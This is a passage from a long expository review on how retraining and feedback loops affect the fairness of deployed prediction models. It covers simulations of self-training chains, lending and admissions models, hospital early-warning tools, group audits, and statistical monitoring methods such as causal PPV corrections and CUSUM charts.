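| FairFace | Predict gender | Seven races, two age bands | Accuracy fell from 57% to chance within 10 generations; equalized odds gap rose by 0.2 | Generations 1–5 |

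FairFace is the best evidence that a loop can create unfairness from unbiased data, because it has roughly equal numbers of each race and gender. However, the models were unfair from the start. The original labelling model was up to 10 points more accurate for some groups than for others, and the first generator made too few images of people who were not white. The loop therefore started with a gap it could widen, even though the data were balanced. The CelebA result in the label chain is weak evidence about feedback, because the first generator already produced far too many images of one class.

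In the full chain on CelebA, men disappeared from the generated images altogether. Wyllie and colleagues count this as the loss of the "minoritized" group, but they labelled women "majoritized" partly because the generators drifted towards them. The experiment shows that a loop can erase a group, but not that the erased group is usually the disadvantaged one.

As the share of generated images in the training data rose from 0% to 90%, accuracy generally fell and the gaps between groups widened. Changing the split between the groups from 50:50 to 90:10 had little effect.

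Judging each model against its predecessor's labels would have missed most of this. By that test, classifiers in the label chain were almost 100% accurate, and their equalized odds gap on ColoredMNIST averaged less than 0.06 in each generation. The gap grew to more than 0.2 when measured against the real labels. Similarly, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that language models trained repeatedly on their own text became less fair well before the usual measures of quality got worse, and in some cases while one of those measures was improving.

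### Rebalancing each generation

Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy based on algorithmic reparation, a proposal by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang to use models to redress past harm instead of only treating groups equally from now on. The remedy, called STAR, changes the batches of examples a model learns from. For a batch of 100 images, it draws 125, sorts them by group and label, and tries to take an equal number from each combination. If a combination runs short, it fills the batch at random from the remaining images. The extra 25 images represent the resources that reparation requires.

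In the label chain, STAR reduced unfairness on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace because the generator had made too few images of the smaller groups to fill their quotas. On ColoredMNIST it also raised accuracy, but after generation 15 the equalized odds gap grew while the demographic parity gap kept shrinking. Equal quotas bring the groups' rates of positive labels closer together, but those rates were unequal in the original labels. Equalized odds is measured against the original labels, so the change counts as error.

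Rebalancing helped much less when half of the training data were real, because there was less damage to undo. In the full chain, it generally worked better on the generators than on the classifiers, but it reduced accuracy somewhat. Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that they had no specific use case and cannot say whether STAR would bring about justice.

Equal quotas would train a hospital's model as if groups A and B were readmitted equally often, which is a strong assumption. This helps if the recorded difference comes from missing diagnoses, but it hides real need if B is sicker. The quotas also rely on recorded labels, so they cannot add back readmissions that were prevented and therefore never recorded.

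### When group size matters

Although a 90:10 split made little difference on ColoredMNIST, small groups often fare badly in practice. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) explains one way this can happen. In their model, people who get poor predictions stop using the service. Their group then supplies less data, so the next model fits it less well, and more of its members leave.

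In one example, a classifier starts out fair, with two groups of 1,000 users each. The chance that a user stays is one minus their group's error rate. The classifier has to draw one boundary for everyone, so lowering the average error means fitting one group better and the other worse. After 500 rounds, almost nobody remains from the group it fits worse.

The two results are compatible. In the test of group size on ColoredMNIST, colour did not affect the right answer, so a model that learned to recognise green digits could also recognise red ones. Hashimoto and colleagues' groups need different decision boundaries, so the model does worse for each group when the other has more influence. Group size should therefore matter most when the groups need different rules, as with heart attack symptoms, which differ between women and men.

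### When decisions change people's prospects

A decision can also change how someone scores next time. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied one round of this in lending. A borrower who repays gains credit score and one who defaults loses it, so for someone who repays with probability ρ the expected change is

c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain and c₋, a negative number, is the loss. Suppose that repaying adds 10 points and defaulting takes away 40. A loan then raises the expected score only of people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. As a bank lends to a larger share of a group, the group's average score rises at first, then levels off, and eventually falls below its starting point because so many of the added borrowers default. Liu and colleagues call this the outcome curve.

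"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" compares a bank that only maximises profit with banks that must also lend to two groups at equal rates, either overall or among people who would repay. Either fairness rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under a mild assumption, the profit-maximising bank never lowers it. But if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, the fairness rules do harm in fewer cases. This matters in medicine, where a proxy such as cost can understate a group's need.

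Most care programmes operate on the rising part of the curve, because an unnecessary phone call rarely harms a patient. Treatments with serious side effects risk reaching the falling part, where equal treatment rates could mean giving one group's patients a drug that does them more harm than good.

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, followed such responses through repeated retraining. In their main example, a college retrains its admissions model every year. Applicants see last year's model and really do improve, but only enough to get in. The college then adds new records labelled by humans and records of past applicants labelled by the model itself to its training data. Because the model labels everyone above its cut-off as qualified, including some who are not, the share of positive labels grows and the next model accepts applicants more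 readily.

Xie and Zhang proved that the expected acceptance rate rises every round, and that it approaches 100% if each round adds few enough human labels relative to model labels. The share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall, because an easier test gives them less reason to improve. In the simulations, each round added 100 human labels and 2,000 model labels.

They then looked at two groups with identical abilities, one of which human labellers underrate. The gap between the groups persists until the model accepts everyone, which is fair only in a trivial sense. Their refined retraining process replaces the yes-or-no labels with random ones. If the model gives an applicant a 70% chance of being qualified, it labels the applicant as qualified with probability 0.7. This is the same kind of sampling that kept bias down in Taori and Hashimoto's example. It stops the acceptance rate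 from climbing toward 100%, but it also preserves the gap that the labellers created. Using the refined process only for the favoured group closes the gap and then reverses it, so the college would have to stop retraining at the right moment, which was round 5 in one of their experiments.

Xie and Zhang show how a college that requires equal acceptance rates every year can keep a disadvantaged group behind. To meet this rule, the college lowers the cut-off for that group, whose applicants then improve only enough to pass it. If they know the cut-off accurately, too few overshoot it for the group to catch up by the ordinary standard. Without the rule, there are always some populations in which the disadvantaged group overtakes the other.

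The theorem shows only that the disadvantaged group can overtake the other without the rule, not that it usually does. "Disadvantaged" here refers to the acceptance rate the group would have if the college dropped the rule. While the rule lasts, both groups get in equally often. The argument hardly applies to a readmission programme, because patients do not work to reach a cut-off for phone calls.

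### Loops that narrow a gap

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) found conditions under which a fairer policy eventually leaves nobody worse off. They compare lending policies that give different weights to fairness, all tuned on the same historical data, and then judge each policy on the population it produces. A policy with more weight on fairness looks worse for the bank at first. But if a loan to a borderline applicant from the disadvantaged group makes that person a better customer than a refusal would have, the bank can eventually earn back what the extra loans cost it.

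That condition is enough when fairness means improving the outcome of the worst-off group, because such a policy never lends less to anyone. When fairness means equalising the groups, the bank may lend less to the advantaged group, and its gains on one group have to outweigh its losses on the other. With real credit score data, policies that gave fairness a small weight did worse than fairer ones under a loss that counts only the loans the bank makes. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a bank loss that counts prediction errors can fall because people have become less creditworthy and their defaults are easier to predict.

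The medical counterpart would be a patient in B who learns to manage heart failure and so needs fewer hospital stays in later years. But a programme with a full list cannot add patients from B without removing others, so the more demanding condition applies.

A gap can also close because the model has stopped working. In one of Wyllie and colleagues' full chains, the classifiers kept taking labels from the original labelling model while the images deteriorated. They eventually gave every image the same answer, and on ColoredMNIST the equalized odds gap fell to zero. A hospital that sees a gap close should check that the model still separates patients who need help from those who don't.

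### Places, reach and effect

Banks and colleges in these models can accept as many people as they like, so the models reveal little about capacity. The earlier example of two groups that take turns can fill part of this gap. B has an untreated risk of 40% and A has 30%, and all the places go to the group with the higher recorded risk. With up to 1,000 places, B loses them at the next update if

f × r × e > 1/4

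where f is the share of B with a place, r is the share of those patients whom staff reach, and e is the proportion by which help cuts their risk. If staff reach everyone and help halves the risk, a programme with fewer than 500 places never triggers a swap. B keeps all the places, as it should while its need is greater. Between 500 and 1,000 places, the groups take turns. With 1,500 places they still take turns at being first in line, but 500 places are left for the other group. The share of B's need that the programme leaves out then alternates between 0% and 50% instead of between 0% and 100%.

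Capacity, reliance and effectiveness affect the gap through their product, which is the fraction of a group's expected readmissions that the programme prevents. A small or weak programme therefore barely changes the data used to retrain the model.

### Searching for the settings that matter

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) helps developers find which of these quantities most affect long-term unfairness. The developer lists the design choices, such as the type of model, and the uncertain facts about the world, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. FairSense simulates combinations of these settings, repeating each combination with random variation until the average result is precise enough. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in long-term unfairness each setting, or pair of settings, explains.

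| Case | Combinations | Settings that explained most | A setting that explained little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 768 | Whether the bank maximises profit or equalises true positive rates (77%) | Score lost after a default (1.4%) |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Type of model (97%) | How hospital visits respond (0.6%) |
| Predictive policing | 105 | Share of crimes that police discover outside predicted hotspots (69%) | Size of the area around a hotspot (0.03%) |

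The opioid case, which uses records from the Boston hospital and a score that doctors see before they prescribe, is the closest to a care programme. The gap in risk scores between men and women grew on average from 0.25% to 2.86%, and grew more with a model that combines decision trees than with a neural network. The cut-off at which doctors acted on the score ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 but was not among the five most influential terms. How often doctors followed the model did matter considerably in the simulations by Adam and colleagues. A likely reason is that every false alarm doctors followed in those simulations became a wrong label, whereas a doctor's decision in the opioid simulation mainly affects later visits.

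These percentages depend on what the researchers chose to vary. The opioid case compared only two types of model, and a setting that explains almost nothing over one range could matter over a wider one. She and colleagues did not check the simulations against real systems, which they say would be very difficult and ethically questionable. They point out that the loan results agree with those of Liu and colleagues, but they based the simulation on that work and used the same data, so the agreement adds little evidence. The tool is best suited to deciding what to measure, such as the discovery of crimes outside the hotspots in the policing case. The equivalent for patients is finding need among those without a place.

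### How close a hospital programme comes

| Condition | In most of these simulations | In a programme like Kaiser's |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new labels that the model shapes | 50% to 100% | About 2.5% among flagged patients |
| Effect of a prediction on the label | The prediction becomes the label | Help prevents the predicted outcome |
| Number of updates | 10 to 90 | Perhaps one a year |
| Number of places | No fixed limit | Limited by staff time |
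| Why people's features change | They aim for the cut-off, or a loan changes their score | Illness and treatment |

The 2.5% is a net figure, the estimated fall in readmissions among patients assigned to the programme. Even so, the difference in scale is large. If the model had shaped 2.5% of the labels in Taori and Hashimoto's setting, the limit on drift would be about 1.03δ, hardly more than the error of a single model. This comparison is rough because their proof does not cover averted outcomes, which push scores down. A hospital that retrained once a year would also need four decades to reach the end of Wyllie and colleagues' longest chains, and patients and treatments would have changed many times by then.

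The simulations come closer to intensive care, where a prediction of death can bring about the death, and to models whose labels depend on a test. In the matched emergency visits in Boston, about nine in ten patients had no blood culture. If an analyst labels those patients as free of infection, most of the labels come from a decision not to test, and a score that guides that decision could shape a large share of its own training data. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how often the score changes whether a doctor orders the test.

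## What real health data show about fairness after launch

Gaps between groups also change in real health records, even for models that nobody acts on. So when a gap opens at a hospital that does act on a model, it is hard to tell whether a feedback loop caused it.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed such gaps for ten years, using data on 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained three random forests on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models did not use race or ethnicity. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with White patients and women with men.

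Each model ran in two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013. A monitoring program tracked the other version's calibration across all patients and raised an alert when calibration got worse. It then applied the mildest correction that worked on recent cases, from shifting every risk by a constant to reshaping the whole calibration curve. These were all recalibrations, so the random forests never changed. Over the ten years, the program corrected the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

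### What updating did to the gaps

The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell more steeply for Black patients. Accuracy here means the share of patients, flagged or not, whom the model classifies correctly. The model had been 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients in the 2013 test data, but it apparently became less accurate for them than for White patients, and that gap grew. The updates raised accuracy in both groups without closing the gap. The results by sex were mixed.

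| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model, accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission model, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality model, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia model, accuracy by sex | Widened | No clear difference |
| Pneumonia model, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and was larger than without updates in later years |

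Applying the same correction to everyone probably does little to change a gap between groups. Recalibration mostly keeps patients in the same order, so when the cut-off is fixed, recalibrating has much the same effect as moving the cut-off. It changes how many people the model flags in both groups, but it cannot fix a feature that has become less informative for one of them.

Such a correction can also make a model miss more patients, as happened with the readmission model. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the frozen model probably came to overstate risk and flag too many patients. The updates restored its accuracy but lowered its sensitivity, the share of readmissions it catches, below the starting level. In a care programme, more patients would then return to hospital without having had a call.

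Accuracy is an awkward measure of fairness for such a programme. Each of the three events happened to fewer than one patient in ten, so accuracy mostly reflects how often the model correctly leaves patients without the event unflagged. From the start, accuracy was 9 to 12.5 points higher for women than for men, depending on the model. Yet the share of readmissions that the readmission model caught was 14 points lower for women than for men, and the share of pneumonia cases caught was 18 points lower. The widening accuracy gap by sex therefore probably means that false alarms rose faster among men. Extra false alarms use up places in the programme, but a hospital worried about unmet need should look first at the women the model missed.

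In the last row of the table, the updates improved calibration for both men and women, but more for men, which widened the gap again. The gap had narrowed earlier only because calibration got worse for men while it held steady for women. If you look only at the gap, this row looks like the clearest case of an update making a model less fair. A hospital that judged the update that way would have rejected it despite the better calibration for both groups.

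The models' own influence cannot have caused any of this drift, because Davis and colleagues built them for the study and no surgeon saw their scores. During the study years, the share of operations on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the rates of all three outcomes were unusual in early 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic began. Other prediction tools in VA hospitals may also have affected some outcomes, but the study does not separate these causes. It shows that fairness drift happens in real records, but not that feedback causes any of it. Because the study was exploratory, the researchers did not correct for the number of trends they tested, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual.

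### Refitting on old or new patients

Recalibration is the lightest kind of update. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) instead refitted the whole model each time. They used data on 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, from four US datasets. A logistic regression predicted which weeks would bring more than three severe episodes of high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. They divided each dataset into six batches by date and compared four ways of updating the model. The table gives the average gap between groups in the true positive rate, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

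| Groups compared | Never retrain | Latest batch only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Caregiver's education | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Household income | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps. Compared with training on all past data, it widened the gaps by age, education and income, but it gave the smallest gap by sex of the four methods. Leaving the model unchanged was no safer, since that gave the largest gaps by sex and education.

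These figures are uncertain. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 participants, so each batch had only about 17 to 30. Splitting so few people into two groups produces sizeable gaps by chance. The researchers also averaged the size of each gap regardless of its direction, so chance gaps that favour different groups raise the average instead of cancelling out.

The researchers measured stability by counting how often the prediction for the same patient and week flipped between one version of the model and the next. In a care programme, a flip would mean that someone gains or loses a place with no change in their health, a harm that group averages miss. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and for 5.2% of girls, compared with 4.2% of boys. In a study of this size, these differences amount to a few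 people.

The researchers also let the model withhold predictions for patients unlike those in its training data, so that a clinician could review their cases. The model often withheld predictions for 8.4% of participants from lower-income households, compared with 5.3% from higher-income ones. Such a safeguard could therefore leave poorer patients with less of any benefit the model brings.

Retraining also fell short for a model of prolonged opioid use. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that retraining improved the model's overall performance but left disparities for patients who had already been exposed to opioids.

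### An early warning system that doctors act on

Since October 2020, a model called CHARTwatch has monitored patients on the general medicine wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto and alerted staff to those at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that unanticipated deaths fell by 26% after launch. If the alerts caused even part of that fall, the hospital's newer records include patients who would have died without an alert.

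In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to measure this contamination to help decide whether to retrain the model. Adam had earlier led the simulations of error amplification. The results appear to be available only as a research poster, which leaves out many details.

The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed. The researchers then simulated retraining at different effective intervention rates, the measure Vaid and colleagues had used in their simulation. A rate of 10% came closest to their observations, in a setting where the model caught 70% of events. Of 100 patients who would have deteriorated without the system, the model would flag 70, and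 the alerts would prevent deterioration in 7. The next training set would record 93 events instead of 100.

AUC (the same measure as AUROC) changed by less than 2% at any single retraining, though the losses accumulated. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger fall, from 0.82 to 0.74, after one retraining at half the rate, in a simulation that also included neglected patients. The Toronto figure deserves more weight as a guide to practice because it is based on how staff responded to real alerts, but it is still partly simulated, since the hospital did not deploy a series of retrained models.

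The 10% rate is also uncertain. If alerts averted 10 outcomes in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. The estimate also depends on clinicians' judgement, because a patient's medical chart can't prove that they would have died without the alert.

Colacci and colleagues also tested a remedy. Before retraining, they removed every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved that patient. They conclude that this may help, but it also removes accurate records. In an invented example, 30 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without help, and the alerts save 3 of them. The remedy removes those 3 misleading records, along with 70 correct records of patients who would not have deteriorated anyway. Every flagged patient left in the data had a bad outcome, so a retrained model could greatly overstate the risk of similar patients.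 The group with the most false alarms would lose the most records of patients who did well, and its risk would seem to rise the most.

The hospital would get little clean data by waiting for times when the system is off. *From compute to care*, an account of how the system runs, reports 52.5 hours of downtime in 584 days.

### Which patients the alerts affected

The retraining tests pool all patients, so the average loss could be small while the loss in one group is larger. Suppose two groups were equally ill, but alerts averted 7 of every 100 events in group A and 14 in group B. The recorded risk of group B would then be 7.5% lower than that of group A.

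Researchers at the hospital separately evaluated how the live model performed across patient groups from late 2020 to mid-2022. Sensitivity was broadly similar by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood. Specificity was lower among the oldest patients, so they had more false alarms. They would therefore lose the most records under the removal remedy.

The largest difference was in what staff did. Among homeless patients at high risk, new code status orders, which record what resuscitation a patient should receive, rose from 2.7% before launch to 27.5% afterwards. Other patients had no significant change. The hospital had paired the alerts with a standard response that included discussing the patient's goals, and homeless patients had previously been less likely to have such orders. This looks like an improvement in care, but it is also direct evidence that a live model can change treatment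 far more in one group than in another. A gap can open at the next update only if there is a difference of this kind.

It is unclear whether the difference has reached the training labels. CHARTwatch predicts transfers to intensive care, among other events, and some patients who discuss their wishes decline intensive care. The evaluation found no significant change in these transfers in any group. Code status could also affect a model through its inputs. For example, the Transitions Program at Kaiser uses resuscitation status as one of five inputs, so better recording in one group could change that group's scores.

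The evaluation had no reliable data on race and used neighbourhood measures instead. It also compared two periods without randomisation, so something other than the alerts may have contributed to the changes.

### Records that older warning scores have shaped

Training on records from before a hospital's first machine learning model may not avoid contamination, because hospitals have long used simpler warning scores, based on vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, to decide which patients need urgent attention. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The early warning paradox* that the care these scores trigger can also prevent the outcomes a new model is trained to predict. The model may then learn to find patients who will deteriorate whatever doctors do, and miss those whom prompt care would save.

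To illustrate this, the researchers used records from King's College Hospital in London to compare how well haemoglobin and age, each used alone, predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat, but it predicted death no better than chance. Age, which they can't treat, was a far stronger predictor. The researchers ask whether a doctor called to an anaemic patient should go to the oldest patient on the ward instead.

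The result fits their argument but does not prove it. Haemoglobin might predict death poorly for other reasons, for instance because many patients have had mild anaemia for years. The experiment did not show how many deaths treatment had prevented. Adding data on transfusions would not have settled this, because doctors give transfusions to the patients who seem sickest.

Logan Ellis and colleagues did not compare groups, but their argument implies that retraining could treat some groups unfairly. If the dangers in group A are mostly treatable and those in group B mostly are not, successful care will make the records understate A's need more than B's. A new model trained on those records would rank A too low from its first day. Comparing it with the old warning score on the same records would not reveal the mistake, because the new model would appear more accurate.

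In two randomised trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, doctors changed their treatment but patients did no better. In one trial, at non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the comparison group. Analysts therefore cannot assume that acting on an alert always prevents a bad outcome, and a correction based on that assumption would add new errors.

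### The search for an audited live programme

No published audit of a care programme or early warning system appears to have compared groups before and after a live model was retrained. The closest evidence comes from two public programmes.

Scotland's SPARRA score has had few chances to be trained on data it helped create, because nobody refitted version 3. Liley and colleagues compared versions 3 and 4 by age and level of deprivation, and found that version 4 generally ranked patients better in every group. However, they judged both versions against recorded admissions, which version 3 may have affected, so the comparison cannot show whether version 4 underestimates need in deprived areas.

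If version 3 did alter the records, the natural place to look for the effect is among patients with scores between 40% and 60%. Thoma and colleagues mention that general practitioners once had incentives to review these patients. Version 4 was better calibrated than version 3, particularly at risks of around 50%, which could reflect successful reviews if version 3 overestimated risk there.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives a reason to expect a weak effect in Scotland. In intensive care, staff may respond to a sepsis alert within 15 minutes and save the patient's life, whereas an emergency admission within the next year has many causes, and the score has only a small influence on them.

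The second programme is REACH VET, which the VA uses to identify veterans at high risk of suicide for extra clinical attention. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes rebuilding the model with data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The first version went into use in 2017, so outreach may have prevented some deaths in those years. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version dropped race and ethnicity and added military sexual trauma and partner violence, after complaints that the VA was overlooking women. Government Executive (2024) reported that the VA would evaluate the new model for bias before launch. Even a thorough evaluation could not isolate the effect of feedback, because the features, method and training data all changed at once.

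Elsewhere, most audits by group cover only one point in time. *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model* (Byrd et al., 2023) tested a warning score from the software company Epic at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. Measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the score, but Epic does not report its performance by group. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues) assessed models of asthma visits and readmissions at New York City's public hospitals.

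Many models have had even less scrutiny. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined four common readmission models, all available for more than a decade, and found little or no research on their bias. For sepsis models, *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* found that two thirds of the studies conducted after launch did not report the model's performance in real use. Of the three that did, two showed marked declines.

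### What an audit would need

*KAISEN* (2026), a proposal for auditing clinical models by group, argues that an audit is useful only if its main measure matches the decision that the score drives. For a programme of follow-up calls, this suggests using the false negative rate at the cut-off for a call, ideally measured on untreated outcomes. The hospital would then need to keep several kinds of record.

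| Record to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every patient's score on the day of the decision, with the model version and cut-off | Nobody can reconstruct whom the model passed over |
| Whom staff called, reached and enrolled, and any exceptions they made | Unequal reach looks like a fault in the model |
| Outcomes for everyone, including at other hospitals, and the tests each patient had | A missing outcome looks like a good one |
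| Group membership, recorded in the same way throughout | A change in who is counted looks like a change in fairness |
| The old version's scores for new patients, hidden from staff | Changes in the patients get mixed up with the effect of retraining |

Existing studies have some of these problems. The Toronto evaluation had no data on how clinicians used the alerts. In Thoma and colleagues' Scottish study, ethnicity was missing for 11.5% of people, and those people tended to be older than the rest.

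The hospital would also need many patients. Suppose the false negative rate is 50% in A and 55% in B. An audit needs about 1,560 readmissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 13% of patients are readmitted, that is about 12,000 discharges per group, or 120,000 in total if B makes up a tenth of all patients. Detecting a five-point change in the gap from one period to another takes about twice as many in each period, although scoring the same patients with both versions of the model would reduce the number. The general medicine service at St. Michael's treats about 4,000 patients a year, so a service of that size would need about 30 years to collect enough discharges for even the simpler comparison.

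## Monitoring when treatment hides the model's errors

Gathering enough patients for a full audit can take years, so until then a hospital has to rely on a dashboard of error rates updated every month or quarter. Many tools lack even this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch.

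An ordinary dashboard compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it can mislead in both of the ways described earlier. When treatment prevents readmissions, a good model looks wrong. For example, two groups with the same untreated risk of 40% had predictive values of 24% and 32%. Deaths after treatment was wrongly withheld also make a bad model look right. Staff may act on the scores more often in one group than in another, so the dashboard can show a gap between groups that does not exist or hide a real one.

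### Correcting for the model's own effect

The preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* shows how large the distortion can get. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate and changed some of the bad outcomes it had correctly predicted into good ones, as if staff had acted on its alerts. As simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model did not change. An AUROC below 0.5 would normally mean that a model ranks patients backwards.

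Their correction for the positive predictive value is

PPV = P(D | flag) − CE(M) / P(flag)

- D is the outcome, such as a readmission.
- P(D | flag) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome in the records after launch.
- P(flag) is the share of all patients whom the model flags. (The preprint uses A, for alert, where this formula has "flag".)
- M is the use of the model, and CE(M) is its causal effect: the outcome rate among all patients, minus the rate the same patients would have had without the model.
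- PPV is the share of flagged patients who would have had the outcome without the model.

The formula assumes that the model changes outcomes only among flagged patients. Dividing its overall effect by the share flagged gives the effect per flagged patient, and subtracting that puts the averted outcomes back. To find CE(M), the analyst needs the effect of the help itself:

CE(M) = E(post) × P(I post) − E(pre) × P(I pre)

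Here I is the intervention, P(I) is the share of all patients who get it, and E is its average effect on the risk of those who do. The labels "pre" and "post" mean before and after launch. In the phone-call example, nobody got a call before launch, so the second term is zero. Calls lowered risk by 20 percentage points and reached 16% of group A and 8% of group B, so the effects are −0.032 for group A and −0.016 for group B.

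The formula also works when the model causes the outcome it predicts. In the earlier intensive care example, doctors acted on false alarms in both groups, but more often in group B. This added 36 deaths per 1,000 patients in group A and 72 in group B.

| Example | Recorded PPV | CE(M) | Share flagged | Corrected PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls, group A | 24% | −0.032 | 20% | 40% |
| Phone calls, group B | 32% | −0.016 | 20% | 40% |
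| Intensive care, group A | 68.2% | +0.036 | 17% | 47.1% |
| Intensive care, group B | 89.4% | +0.072 | 17% | 47.1% |

If the hospital with the phone calls flagged only 10% of each group, at the same risks, the effects would be −0.016 and −0.008, and both groups would still return to 40%.

A similar formula corrects the false negative rate, which matters more for a care programme:

FNR = P(D | no flag) × P(no flag) / [P(D) − CE(M)]

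In the phone-call example, this changes the recorded rates of 62.5% in A and 55.6% in B to 50% in both.

### When the correction fails in one group

The correction fails if the model affects anyone it did not flag. That could happen if nurses see every patient's score, or if calls to flagged patients leave less time for the rest. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't suit a ward alarm that recalculates risk every few minutes.

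The hardest requirement to meet is an accurate estimate of the help's effect. That estimate depends on the exchangeability assumption described earlier, also called no unmeasured confounding. Ansari and colleagues tested the correction on a million simulated patients, and the corrected values stayed close to the true ones. But their simulated clinicians never used unrecorded information about patients to decide whom to treat, so the assumption held by design.

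Suppose it fails only in group B of the phone-call example. The flagged patients whom staff reach have more stable homes and an untreated risk of 34%, while the rest have a risk of 44%. The average untreated risk is still 40%, and a call still halves the risk, to 17% for those reached. An analyst with no data on home life compares 17% with 44% and estimates that calls reduce risk by 27 percentage points, instead of the true 17. B's corrected predictive value is then 44% and its false negative rate is 47.6%. B now appears slightly better served than A, although staff reach B's patients half as often.

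Making the same mistake in both groups can also create a gap in predictive value. The error in the predictive value is the error in the estimated effect multiplied by the number of extra interventions per flag, which is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. If the analyst overstated the benefit of a call by 5 points in both groups, A's predictive value would be 4 points too high and B's would be 2 points too high.

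Ansari and colleagues point out that a model cannot increase the total number of interventions where capacity is fixed, as in a full intensive care unit, so the error should be close to zero. This is less reassuring when comparing groups, because the model can still shift beds from group B to group A. Interventions then rise in A and fall in B, and any mistake in the estimated effect of help pushes the two corrected values in opposite directions. An analyst should at least repeat the correction with a smaller and a larger effect in each group and check whether the gap between the groups remains.

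### Adding up small errors

Anyone who checks a noisy rate every month will eventually see an alarming one by chance. Dolin and colleagues therefore argue for monitoring with tests whose error rates are known. One such test is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which comes from industrial quality control.

In the simplest version of the method, the analyst subtracts the predicted risk from each new outcome (1 or 0) and adds the result to a running total. If the predictions are right, the total fluctuates around zero. If the true risk is 15% where the model predicts 10%, the total rises by 0.05 per patient on average. After 100 patients it should be about 5, whereas chance alone typically moves it by about 3. After 400 patients it should be about 20, against about 6 for chance.

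Since nobody knows when a change will begin, the analyst calculates the sum from every possible starting point and plots the largest. An alarm sounds when that sum crosses a control limit. To set the limit, the analyst repeatedly simulates outcomes as if nothing had changed and picks a value that only a small share of the simulations, say 10%, ever cross.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts the chart for models that prompt treatment. The adapted chart adds up errors only for untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment has not altered. Most of these patients have low scores, so their overall error rate is a poor guide to the model's errors in other patients. The chart therefore tests whether untreated patients with a given score still have the same risk as before.

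This works if treated and untreated patients with the same score have the same underlying risk. It can also work if their risks differ by a constant amount over time, because a constant bias cancels out when the analyst looks for change. In fairness monitoring, however, that difference may change. If a hospital hires interpreters, staff will start to reach patients in B whom they used to miss, which changes the mix of patients who remain untreated. B's chart could then raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. In one simulation, the mix of untreated patients changed at the same moment as the model's performance, and the chance of detecting the problem dropped by 30%.

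How quickly the chart detects a problem also depends on how much clinicians trust the model. In the phone-call example, 40 of the 200 flagged patients in A go without help, compared with 120 of 200 in B, so a problem among high-risk patients would take longer to show up in A. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who ignored the model, clinicians who treated patients in proportion to predicted risk, and clinicians who treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Greater trust delayed detection substantially when risks changed most among high-risk patients, but it made little difference when risks changed equally at both ends of the scale, because enough affected low-risk patients remained untreated.

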